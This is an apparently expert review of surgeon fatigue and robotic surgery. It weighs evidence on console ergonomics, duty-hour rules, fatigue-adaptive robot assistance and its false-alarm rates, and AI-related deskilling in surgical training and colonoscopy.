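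In the Timișoara sleep study, trainees using robotic controls performed clearly worse after a night shift. A robot therefore doesn't fully offset the effects of fatigue, at least for inexperienced surgeons. The study didn't test hand-held instruments, so whether fatigue affects surgeons less when they use a robot remains unknown. To find out, researchers would have to test surgeons skilled in both methods with each one, when rested and when short of sleep, and inspect their stitches.

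### What the console relieves and what it adds

Operating by robot changes which muscles a surgeon strains, even when the surgeon is rested. Shugaba and colleagues reviewed ten studies that compared robotic with laparoscopic surgery. Muscles in the back and forearm generally worked less with the robot, but the trapezius, which runs from the neck to the shoulder, worked harder in several studies. In one, surgeons experienced with robots used the trapezius about equally in both methods, so part of the extra strain may come from inexperience. In *Comparative Study of Ergonomics in Conventional and Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery* (2024), an index of muscle fatigue averaged 11.4% when expert surgeons stitched with laparoscopic instruments in a simulator and 2.1% when they used a robot.

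Shugaba and colleagues reviewed ten studies, seven of which found a lower mental workload with the robot. But only three of the ten observed live operations, and the rest used simulated tasks. Of those three, one found a lower mental workload and two found no difference. Shugaba and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

The experiment by Moore and colleagues illustrates why simulated tasks may make the robot look better than it would in real surgery. Thirty-two surgeons moved foam balls and threaded a rope with both systems. On the ball task, they made fewer errors with the robot and reported a lower SURG-TLX workload, mainly because they felt less stress. Their heart rhythm did not differ significantly. But the tasks were short, and the surgeons never had to move the camera, which is one of the console's extra demands. Intuitive funded the research but had no part in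 its design or analysis.

In a real operation, the surgeon has to control several instruments and the camera, work the pedals and clutch, and judge tension by eye if the system has no force feedback. Wong and Crowe describe a study of live operations in which mental demand was higher with the robot than with laparoscopy. But different surgeons performed the two types of operation, which may explain some of the difference.

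According to Agarwal and colleagues, surgeons shorter than 162 cm or taller than 185 cm may have to sit awkwardly at the console. A short surgeon who raises the seat to reach the viewer may struggle to reach the pedals, while a tall one has to bend the neck and trunk. Hours of looking into the viewer can also cause dry eyes, eyestrain and headaches.

Surgeons who sit at a robot's console can still have pain during long operations. In one of the live studies that Shugaba and colleagues reviewed, 24 surgeons reported less physical discomfort overall with the robot, but experienced surgeons had significant back pain after 150 minutes at the console. The average robotic operation in that study lasted 157 minutes, compared with 119 for laparoscopy. In a survey of more than 400 surgeons, which Cumpanas and colleagues cite, 56% reported physical symptoms after robotic operations. Shugaba and colleagues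 give a range of 73% to 90% for laparoscopy. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, but their results all indicate that the robot reduces discomfort without eliminating it.

### Breaks, schedules and duty rules

Hospitals can also reduce fatigue without new technology. The simplest option is short breaks, which should be easier to take in robotic surgery because the surgeon at the console is not wearing sterile clothing. In one study that Agarwal and colleagues review, stretching for 90 seconds during operations reduced pain and improved surgeons' own ratings of their focus, without making the operations longer. In another, 88% of surgeons said their focus had improved or stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence that breaks help because it includes surgeons who noticed no change.

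Other studies found that breaks did not improve heart rate and that fatigue depended on the length of the operation, not on breaks. The surgeons in the four-hour simulator study had a break every hour and their performance still declined, though they might have done worse without the breaks. Breaks probably help with stiffness and discomfort, but the evidence that they preserve performance is weak. Surgeons also forget to take breaks, so a team needs someone or something to remind them.

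A short break can't make up for a night of lost sleep, but Cumpanas and colleagues cite evidence in their sleep study that a nap of 5 to 15 minutes improves alertness for one to three hours. After a nap of 30 minutes or more, people can be groggy for about 20 minutes, so a surgeon should not return to the console immediately.

Hospitals can divide long operations among surgeons. At a center in Mansoura, Egypt, one team removes the bladder and a fresh team builds the replacement, so that nobody starts the delicate reconstruction tired. Surgeons can also take turns if they have two consoles. Dividing the work adds a handover, but the German trial of anesthesiologists suggests that a planned handover between trained people doesn't necessarily harm patients.

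Limits on working hours are more controversial. The United States limits the hours of trainees but not of fully qualified surgeons. The limits have had mixed success, according to *The Impact of Surgical Scheduling on Outcomes in Lumbar Laminectomy*, which cites an analysis that found no difference in deaths or readmissions. Shorter shifts mean more handovers and less time to learn, which may offset some of the benefit of rest.

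Le and colleagues want international rules modeled on those in aviation. They propose at least 11 hours of rest between duties, a limit on consecutive night shifts, and enough time for six hours of sleep before a planned operation. If a surgeon is too tired, they say, the hospital should postpone the operation or call in a colleague from a backup roster. They also recommend monitoring fatigue with questionnaires or wearable devices, and telling patients if their surgeon is seriously short of sleep. Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher, told Fierce Healthcare that patients have a right to know. Govindarajan, however, wrote that his team's results suggest qualified surgeons' hours may not need broad changes for now, The Hospitalist reported.

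If the Ontario surgeons did well because the most exhausted among them postponed their operations, then postponing works, and a rule would extend the practice to surgeons who don't feel free to postpone. A rule that covers only planned operations after a night with little sleep would also cost much less than a general limit on hours. But it would need a backup roster, which small hospitals may be unable to staff, especially for robotic operations that only one or two of their surgeons can perform.

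## Should a robot change its help when the surgeon is tired?

A duty schedule can keep an exhausted surgeon away from the console, but it can't help one who tires in the fourth hour of an operation. A robot might help if it could detect the surgeon's fatigue and adjust its assistance. Researchers have built prototypes that respond to a surgeon's workload or attention, and have tested them on simulators, practice models and synthetic bone. None of these tests involved a patient or was designed to study tired surgeons.

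In such a system, sensors record signals from the surgeon, software estimates the surgeon's state from them, and the robot changes its assistance. The software then measures again to check whether the change helped. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built on a da Vinci research robot. The user wore an electrode cap and eye-tracking glasses while sewing with two of the robot's arms inside a model that filled with mock blood. When the software estimated that the user's workload was high, a third arm moved a suction tool to the largest pool of blood.

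### What sensors can measure

Eye trackers record where people look, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. *Advances in objective assessment of ergonomics in endoscopic surgery* reports that pupils typically widen as a task gets harder, but *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* reports that they shrink with mental fatigue. In a tired surgeon doing difficult work, the two effects could cancel out. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, a meta-analysis, describes one experiment in which fatigue reduced pupil size and another in which it made no difference. *Eye Tracking for Tele-robotic Surgery* (2023) explains that tracking is also harder at the console, because surgeons look steeply downward into the viewer and something may block the tracker's view of the eye.

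Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Another method shines near-infrared light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Heart sensors are easier to wear, but heart rhythm responds to physical as well as mental load. *Joint Surgeon Attributes Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2018) combined heart, brain, muscle and sweat signals with wrist movement in twelve surgeons on a da Vinci simulator. A 2026 study covered in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery* showed that recording such signals during real operations is also feasible.

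Instrument motion would be the most convenient sign of fatigue, because the robot already records it and the surgeon doesn't have to wear a sensor, but it is ambiguous. In the Timișoara sleep study, trainees' instruments traveled farther after a night shift. In the laparoscopic trial *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, instruments moved more slowly and traveled less far after sleep loss, and error rates did not change significantly. Software that treated longer paths as a sign of fatigue would have rated participants in the laparoscopic trial as less tired after sleep loss.

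### How accurate are the estimates?

Studies of surgical tasks report accuracies from about 78% to 93%, but they tested their models on the same people who supplied the training data.

| Study | People | What the model had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barragan and colleagues, EEG | 8 | normal from reversed robot controls | 78% |
| Barragan and colleagues, EEG and eye tracking | 10 students | sewing with bleeding from sewing without it | 80% |
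| Jin and colleagues, EEG, blood oxygen and pupils | 5 interns | four versions of a laparoscopic peg task | 93% |

In the EEG-only test, Barragan and colleagues at least used recordings from different days for training and testing. That model needed 170 seconds of data to reach 78%. Adding eye tracking reduced this to about 25 seconds, which is still a long time if a surgeon's attention has lapsed while an instrument is moving.

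The highest figure in the table, from *Identification of Cognitive Workload during Surgical Tasks with Multimodal Deep Learning* (Jin, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2022), is the least reassuring. The study used 70% of its data for training and the rest for testing. It had five participants, and 70% of five is three and a half, so at least one person's data must have been in both sets. The interns moved pegs undisturbed, while counting down from 1,000 in sevens, while a hospital bleeper sounded, or with both distractions. Their own ratings and the blood-oxygen measurements indicated that the subtraction raised their workload but the bleeper did not. The model still distinguished the bleeper task from the undisturbed one, so it was probably recognizing tasks rather than levels of workload.

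*Estimating cognitive workload in robot assisted surgery using time and frequency features* (Atheef and Powar, 2026) reports R² values of up to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect prediction. But the study used the average EEG signal in a region of the brain during one second as its measure of workload, and the model predicted that average from EEG features that included it. The result shows that software can recover one property of a signal from others, not that it can detect how hard a surgeon is working.

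Brain and heart signals vary greatly between people, so a model that works for the surgeons it was trained on may fail for the next one. Purdue University's *HEAL paper on Multimodal Physiological Sensing published in ACM THRI* reports 83% accuracy for a model, and its developers also tested how well it generalized across surgeons and tasks. A hospital should ask for the result of that test rather than the 83% figure. By contrast, *Predicting task performance in robot-assisted surgery using physiological stress and subjective workload* (Wei, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) used data from only one expert.

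These models also estimate workload or performance, not fatigue. *Cognitive state monitoring* cites eye-tracking models that detected levels of mental fatigue with 87% to 92% accuracy outside surgery, but they may be less accurate at a surgical console. *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024) calls reliable real-time measurement of cognitive load an open problem.

### Why most alarms would be false

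Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms if the condition it detects is uncommon. Suppose a surgeon is impaired 10% of the time. A detector has a sensitivity of 85%, so it raises an alarm in 85% of checks when the surgeon is impaired. Its specificity is also 85%, so it stays silent in 85% of checks when the surgeon is fine. In 1,000 checks:

| | Surgeon impaired | Surgeon not impaired |
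|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85 | 135 |
| No alarm | 15 | 765 |

share of alarms that are correct = 85 ÷ (85 + 135) ≈ 39%

With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which is closer to the prototypes' results, the share of alarms that are correct falls to 31%. This problem does not show up in laboratory tests because participants spend about half their time in the difficult condition. If the surgeon were impaired half the time, 85% of the alarms in the example would be correct.

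If the detector's errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78%, but the detector would miss 28% of impaired periods instead of 15%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a surgeon whose normal heart rhythm resembles a tired person's will trigger the alarm again a minute later. Comparing each surgeon with their own rested recordings should reduce such errors.

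### The case for more help

A tired surgeon has less spare capacity, so it seems sensible for the robot to take over some of the work. In the suction experiment, students finished the sewing task in 334 seconds on average with the robot's help and 486 seconds when they controlled the suction tool themselves. Their workload ratings were also lower with help, at 23 out of 60 compared with 35. The paper gives the number of participants as eight in one place and ten in another.

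*An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance* (Yang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) tested a workload-triggered suction tool with nine new surgical trainees. *Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction for Robotic-assisted Surgical Settings* (Yang, Layadi and colleagues, 2023) tested one with 15 participants. Both reported better performance and lower perceived workload with the tool than without it.

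However, these comparisons can't show that workload is a good trigger. Barragan and colleagues' participants had to press a pedal to switch between sewing and suction, so almost any automatic suction would have saved them time. A robot that removed blood whenever its camera detected some might have done as well. The result of the loop's final step was also unclear, because the students felt less burdened but the software's workload index did not fall significantly. A robot relying on that index would have registered little benefit.

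A robot can also give extra help when it isn't needed. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't distinguish workload caused by bleeding from workload caused by something else. A surgeon concentrating on a delicate artery could trigger the suction tool even without bleeding, and in their experiment the tool sometimes blocked the view.

Extra help is more dangerous when it gives the robot more autonomy. If a robot takes over stitching because the surgeon's attention is failing, the patient's safety depends on that same surgeon noticing the robot's mistakes. If the robot blends its commands with the surgeon's, it also has to infer what the surgeon intends. *Unraveling the Connection* (2025) proposes research on how workload affects such inferences. If they become less accurate under strain, a robot that takes more control when the surgeon is overloaded does so when it is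 most likely to misjudge the surgeon's goal.

### The case for less help

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*. Their robot, which drills pilot holes for screws in the spine, helps less when the surgeon looks away. The surgeon controls the drill with a force-feedback handle and wears an augmented-reality headset that shows an enlarged model of the vertebra, the drill and the planned path.

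The headset tracks the surgeon's gaze. Software calculates the attention level, A, as the share of the past two seconds in which the surgeon's gaze rested on the vertebra, drill or path. The robot's share of control, w, depends on it:

w = 0 if A is below 0.1

w = (A − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 if A is between 0.1 and 0.9

w = 1 if A is above 0.9

A surgeon who has looked at the task for one of the past two seconds has an attention level of 0.5, so the robot's share, w, is also 0.5. The robot drills by itself at 1 mm per second when w is 1, and the drill advances only if the surgeon pushes the handle when w is 0. At every value of w, the handle strongly resists sideways movement, which keeps the drill on its planned line.

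If an attentive surgeon suddenly looks away, the robot's share stays at 1 for 0.2 seconds, then falls to zero over 1.6 seconds. By a simple calculation, the drill advances about 1 mm in that time, plus a little more because the software smooths the attention signal. Without the attention rule, it would advance 20 mm during a 20-second distraction, two-thirds of the way through the 30 mm hole in the experiment.

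Three participants drilled into synthetic bone under full robot control, full manual control and the attention rule. Partway through, they had to spend 20 seconds solving arithmetic problems on a separate screen. With the attention rule, the drill moved least during the distraction, and participants exerted the least force over the whole task. Three people are too few to establish a benefit, but the experiment illustrates the argument that a robot should reduce its help so that it doesn't keep drilling while nobody is watching.

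The rule has weaknesses too. A tired surgeon can stare at the drill without paying attention, and the software would then give the robot full control with nobody effectively supervising it. A surgeon may also have good reason to look away, for example to check the patient's blood pressure. Although the handle resists sideways movement, it moves freely along the drilling line at w = 0, so a distracted surgeon who leans on it could drill too deep. A firm depth limit would have to stay in force.

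Reducing help could injure the patient if the robot is holding an organ out of the way or keeping a vessel closed. A tired but attentive surgeon would also lose assistance when it might be most useful.

Lapses of attention and fatigue call for different responses, because a lapse can last a few seconds while fatigue builds up over hours. When attention lapses, the robot should pause any cutting, drilling or sewing it is doing by itself, and continue to hold whatever it is holding. When the surgeon is tired but watching, the robot can take over secondary work such as suction, and the surgeon could choose a lower speed limit near fragile tissue. Boundaries that protect the patient should stay in force in both cases. A tired surgeon should not get a more autonomous robot to supervise unless somebody else is also watching.

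### Help that responds to emotions

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance that responds to a person's emotional state. In three non-surgical tasks, thirty people controlled two robot arms to put blocks into a cup, insert test tubes into a rack, and hold a tube with one arm while inserting a block with the other.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of ten. One group had no help, and another had help that depended on the geometry of the task. In the third, software estimated each person's state from facial video, heart signals and arm movements, and triggered help after a full second of evidence that the person was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. One robot arm then moved to the target by itself, while the person kept control of the other. The help did not stop just because the person's mood improved.

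| Average | No help | Triggered by geometry | Triggered by emotional state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time points labeled "focused" or "happy" | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Time points labeled with a negative state | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload in the test-tube task (0 to 10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Sense of overall control (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of the test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

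Participants later labeled their own states while watching recordings. Liang and colleagues emphasize the 39.7% increase in positive states with help triggered by emotion compared with no help, but the increase compared with help triggered by geometry was 7.8 percentage points, and negative states were slightly more common. People in the emotion group felt most in control, but they also reported the highest mental workload in the test-tube task and completed the least of that task. They were slightly less satisfied than the geometry group. Each group had ten different people and the results are only descriptive statistics, so chance could explain any of these differences.

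The software identified the correct state only 25.9% of the time. Participants were focused for most of the task, so a program that always guessed "focused" would probably have been right more often. If the emotion group did benefit, it may have been because of when or how often the help came, rather than because the software read emotions accurately. Testing this would require another group that received the same amount of help at random times.

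### Changes the surgeon doesn't notice

In that experiment, messages on the screen announced the robot's help, but participants missed them because they were concentrating so hard on the camera picture. Some then briefly struggled against the robot for control. The moving handle was meant to signal the change physically, but a person feels it move only after the robot has taken over.

A gradual change could be harder to notice. Suppose a robot blends the surgeon's commands with its own, and its own command is zero. If the surgeon's share of control falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a hand movement that used to move the instrument 9 mm will move it 6 mm. The surgeon may compensate by moving farther, and then overshoot when the share returns to 0.9. A robot should therefore not change its share of control during a cut or a stitch. It could wait for a pause, signal the change with a vibration in the hand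 controls, and keep displaying the current setting.

Surgeons should also be able to refuse extra help easily, since the detector will often be wrong. In the suction experiment, users could take back the suction tool at any time, though few did, and a marker in their view showed where the tool was heading. Surgeons should also be free to continue by hand after the robot has paused. But it would be reasonable to prevent them from overriding the pause to have the robot keep drilling while nobody is watching.

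### Who should see the data?

Records of surgeons' fatigue could help a hospital plan better schedules, but the hospital could also use them to discipline surgeons or decide whose contracts to renew. If a fatigue alarm went off shortly before a patient was injured, the patient's lawyer could present it as proof that the surgeon was unfit to operate.

A single alarm would be poor evidence that a surgeon was impaired. If the 85% detector from the earlier example checked once per minute and its errors were independent, a fully rested surgeon would have about an 80% chance of setting off at least one alarm in any ten minutes. An investigator would therefore find an alarm before almost any complication. The lack of an alarm would not prove that the surgeon was fit either, since the detector also misses some impaired periods.

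Surgeons who fear such uses may refuse to wear the sensors. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Approaches to Managing Surgeon Fatigue and Improving Performance*, an editorial, asks whether surgeons will embrace AI-driven responses to fatigue. Brain and heart recordings may also reveal medical conditions unrelated to the operation. The simplest protection is for the console to process the raw signals and then delete them, and for the hospital to agree in advance not to use the estimates to judge individuals.

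Deleting everything would make it harder to investigate an injury that happened after the robot changed its help because of a fatigue estimate. The hospital could instead keep a log of each change and the estimate that triggered it, without the underlying brain and heart signals, and open the log only to investigate an incident.

### Suggesting a break or calling a colleague

The editorial points out that scheduled breaks and limits on working hours don't respond to changes in fatigue during an operation. A fatigue detector could suggest a break when the surgeon seems to need one, without changing the robot's behavior.

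False alarms matter less if the response is mild. Suppose the software assesses the surgeon every half hour during a three-hour operation, again with 85% specificity. A surgeon who stays alert throughout would get about one needless suggestion. If it led to 90 seconds of stretching, it would do little harm. The same false alarm could do more harm if it changed how the instruments responded to the surgeon's hands.

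The software should hold any suggestion to take a break until the next natural pause. Workload is highest during a crisis such as a bleed, when the surgeon can't stop and a message would only distract. Breaks may relieve stiffness more than they improve performance, so a surgeon who still seems impaired after one needs a different response.

Calling a colleague is more disruptive, and an alarm with a 39% chance of being correct doesn't justify it alone. It would make more sense if the surgeon also reported being tired, or if the team had noticed unusual mistakes. The colleague could start by watching, acting as the second supervisor that an autonomous robot needs when the surgeon is tired. If the surgeon then had to stop, the colleague would already know the state of the operation.

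## Does assistance build surgical skill or weaken it?

A surgeon who takes over from a robot must be able to finish the operation without its help. Researchers know little about whether surgeons will keep that ability or whether trainees will acquire it. Two small simulator experiments suggest that a robot can help beginners learn by guiding their hands, but neither followed participants for longer than a week. The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where two studies had different results.

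### Performing well and learning

Suppose Ana and Ben practice tracing the edge of a tumor in a simulator. A robot pulls Ana's hand toward the edge, so she strays from it by 2 mm on average. Ben has no help and strays by 4 mm. A week later, both trace the same edge without help. Ben still strays by 4 mm but Ana strays by 6 mm, so she learned less even though she performed better during practice.

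The test a week later measures retention, which is how much of a skill remains after a break. If Ana and Ben then traced an organ they had never practiced on, their results would measure transfer, which is how well a skill carries over to a new task. Scores achieved with the robot's help can't measure retention or transfer.

The guidance hypothesis, from research on how people learn movements, could explain Ana's result. A learner normally makes a movement, sees the error and adjusts the next attempt. Constant outside correction reduces the error immediately, but the learner may come to depend on it and get less practice at detecting and correcting errors. *Surgeon Training with Haptic Devices for Computer and Robot Assisted Surgery* (Ovur, Cobanaj and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to the psychologist Richard Schmidt. He proposed reducing guidance gradually as the learner improves, and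 did not conclude that all guidance is harmful.

Physical guidance has two further drawbacks. People generally learn less when something moves their hand than when they move it themselves and make mistakes. The guidance also changes the task, because the handle pulls toward the right path during practice but won't in an unassisted operation. Ovur and colleagues report that earlier studies of such forces variously found benefits, no effect and harm.

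Blending the trainee's commands with the robot's might be worse for learning than pushing the trainee's hand, because the instrument no longer shows trainees the result of their own movement. In *Sense of Agency and Skills Learning in Virtual-Mediated Environment*, Cesari, D'Aversa and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 studies with 428 participants. Sense of agency and learning both declined when what people saw did not match how they had moved, and larger mismatches had larger effects. Most of the mismatches were delays or distortions rather than assistance, so the review is only weak evidence about the effects of blending.

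### Guiding a beginner's hand

Ovur and colleagues tested guidance that fades. They divided 27 people without medical training into three groups of nine and had everyone trace each of seven shapes 15 times with a force-feedback device. The shapes ranged from a circle to the outline of a kidney's artery. One group felt no added force, and another felt only damping, which resists fast movement. For the third group, the device pulled the hand toward the line. The pull started at full strength for each shape and fell by a quarter of that strength after every three attempts, so the last three were unassisted.

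The guided group was still more accurate than the other two in those last three attempts. Damping made no significant difference. People improved most on the most complex shape, the artery.

In the trial, accuracy did not collapse as soon as the pull stopped, which is evidence against the strongest version of the guidance hypothesis. But the unassisted attempts came immediately after the guided ones, so the trial did not test retention. It did not test transfer either, because guidance returned at full strength with each new shape. No group had constant guidance, so fading may not have been the reason for the good result. The result is also less certain than the statistics suggest, because Ovur and colleagues pooled ten people's results on seven shapes into 70 data points per attempt and counted one surgeon's results in all three groups.

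In *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics*, Rota, Fan and De Momi (2025) tested whether skills practiced with guidance transfer to new tasks without it. Eight novices used the console of a da Vinci research robot to practice four simple tasks in a simulator, such as following a path and moving rings. They repeated each task three times a day for four days. Half of them felt forces that guided their hands toward targets or away from obstacles. After two days without training, all eight attempted four new tasks modeled on real operations, without guidance.

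| New task | Main skill required | Median score of the group that had trained with guidance, compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Liver resection | wrist movement and stability | 21.5% higher |
| Thymectomy (removing the thymus gland) | hand–eye coordination | 13.1% higher |
| Suturing | passing objects between hands | 8.4% higher |
| Nephrectomy (removing a kidney) | depth perception | 2.7% lower |

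The results are encouraging because nobody had help on the final day and the tasks were new, but each group had only four people. Eight people can be split between the two groups in 70 ways, so the four most talented would all be in the guided group by chance in about one of every 70 experiments, and three of the four would be there much more often. Rota and colleagues report no unassisted test before training that could reveal such an imbalance, and no significance test for the transfer results.

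The scores are also hard to interpret. Each is a weighted average of measurements such as distance from the target, divided by the same measurements for an expert surgeon. As printed, the formula gives higher scores to people with larger errors, although the paper treats higher scores as better. The actual calculation presumably gave higher scores for smaller errors, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

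Participants did not repeat the original four tasks on the last day, so the experiment did not measure how well they retained what they had practiced. Rota and colleagues say the effects over months or years have not yet been investigated.

### Software as a tutor

Software can also teach by commenting on a trainee's performance instead of moving their hands. In a randomized trial published in 2022 by a neurosurgical simulation laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, medical students coached by an AI tutor scored higher than students taught remotely by experts.

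A later analysis from the laboratory, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023), found that an AI-enhanced curriculum had side effects. The study included 14 experts and 46 students, who were either on the AI curriculum or in a control group. The students on the AI curriculum changed significantly on 52 measures that it did not teach, while the control group did not. Some changes were improvements, such as less damage to healthy tissue. Students got worse on other measures, including the speed of their dominant hand and how quickly they removed the tumor.

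A beginner who works slowly and spares healthy tissue is safer than one who works fast and damages it, so this trade-off may be reasonable early in training. But it would become a problem if trainees stayed slow, since longer operations carry their own risks. A school that tested only what its AI tutor taught would not notice this problem, so trainees who practice with such a tutor need a broader assessment.

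There is little evidence on how long the gains from AI-assisted training last. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, a review of 13 studies, reports consistent improvements in dexterity and stitch precision, but most of the studies lasted a single session and did not track retention. The evidence for simulator training in general is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* cites randomized evidence from before the current wave of AI that virtual reality practice improved performance in the operating room. It has not yet been shown that AI feedback adds to that benefit.

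### Never learning a skill and losing one

Deskilling can mean losing an ability because a machine does the work, or never acquiring it. A surgeon who has sewn by hand for 20 years might become slower at hand sewing after letting a robot do it for two years, and a trainee who has always had the robot may never learn to sew well.

Researchers can detect a loss of skill by comparing surgeons with their own earlier performance. Trainees have no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers need a similar group who trained without AI assistance. A short refresher may restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it needs the full training.

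Orthopedic surgeons Vaishya and Vaish (2026) argue in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that trainees are more vulnerable to deskilling than experienced surgeons. An experienced surgeon can check the software's plan for a complex fracture against years of cases. A trainee who always sees the plan first may become good at checking plans without learning to make them. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

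### What happened in Polish colonoscopy clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is often measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then used the software on some days and not on others, as part of a randomized trial. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more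 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI arrived | After it arrived, AI off | After it arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

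The table also casts doubt on the benefit of AI itself. The AI seemed to raise detection by about 3 points compared with days when it was off, but detection with AI was no better than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because their comparison groups included doctors who had become used to it.

### Lost skill or a busier clinic?

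The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which gave the centers room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that a heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or short of time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

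The centers with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some centers dropped more than others, but it would explain the overall drop only if detection rates had been unusually high overall in the months before AI.

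Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as an alternative to deskilling. Their letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, appeared in the journal that published the study. They suggest that doctors whose software reliably finds polyps may practice searching less and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Doctors could plausibly gain from this shift, but the study measured no such gain.

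The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to the letters they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The more cautious description fits the evidence better.

### A Norwegian study finds no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They classed doctors with fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies as inexperienced.

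| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The inexperienced doctors' unadjusted rate was higher afterward, but the difference nearly disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase.

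The two colonoscopy studies, both co-authored by Yuichi Mori, are less contradictory than they seem. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

Although the study found no significant change for the experienced doctors, their detection rate could still have dropped by 5 points, to about 23%, the lower end of the confidence interval. The study also can't show whether AI held the inexperienced doctors back, because it had no comparison group that never used AI. On average, these doctors were 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and they might have improved more in that time without AI.

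### Is there a surgical equivalent?

Searching the bowel wall for polyps in a colonoscopy is somewhat like looking for a ureter that an overlay usually outlines in robotic surgery, but it has little in common with suturing. Three of the 19 Polish doctors were general surgeons, but they too were doing colonoscopies, not operations. Their detection rate fell from 21.8% to 13.5%. They performed only 74 of the later examinations, and a simple calculation of sampling error puts the change anywhere between a drop of 19 percentage points and a rise of 2.

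No comparable study of surgeons appears to exist. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery* concludes that nobody has yet established a loss of manual skill from AI in that field, though it considers the risk plausible. Vaishya and Vaish write about orthopedics, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology, pathology and colonoscopy.

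Researchers could run a surgical version in a simulator. They could have surgeons dissect around a ureter for several months, some with an overlay and some without, then test both groups with the overlay off, immediately and again weeks later. If the overlay group did worse at first but recovered within a few cases, the problem would be habit, but if they stayed worse, they would have lost skill.

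### Less time at the controls

Robots can reduce trainees' practice even without AI. In open surgery, a trainee stands at the same table as the surgeon, holds tissue and gradually takes over more of the work. With a single-console robot, one person controls the instruments, and the surgeon often doesn't need a second skilled person to help.

Matt Beane, who studies how technology changes work, compared training in open and robotic surgery over two years of fieldwork at American teaching hospitals and published the results in 2019. Trainees learned open surgery well by gradually taking part in operations, but robotic surgery greatly limited what they could do. Only a minority became competent in robotic surgery, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialized in robotics early at the expense of general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and sought out operations where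 they could struggle with little supervision. The last method is worrying for patients because trainees are working near the limit of their ability when the expert is not watching.

A second console makes it easier for the surgeon to give a trainee control and take it back, since neither has to change seats. But the trainee may still get no practice, because the surgeon can keep control throughout while the trainee watches in 3D. The amount of practice depends on the trainee's time in control. In a 150-minute operation, a trainee who controls the instruments for 10% of the time gets 15 minutes of practice and one who controls them for 60% gets 90 minutes, but a list of completed cases would show one operation for each.

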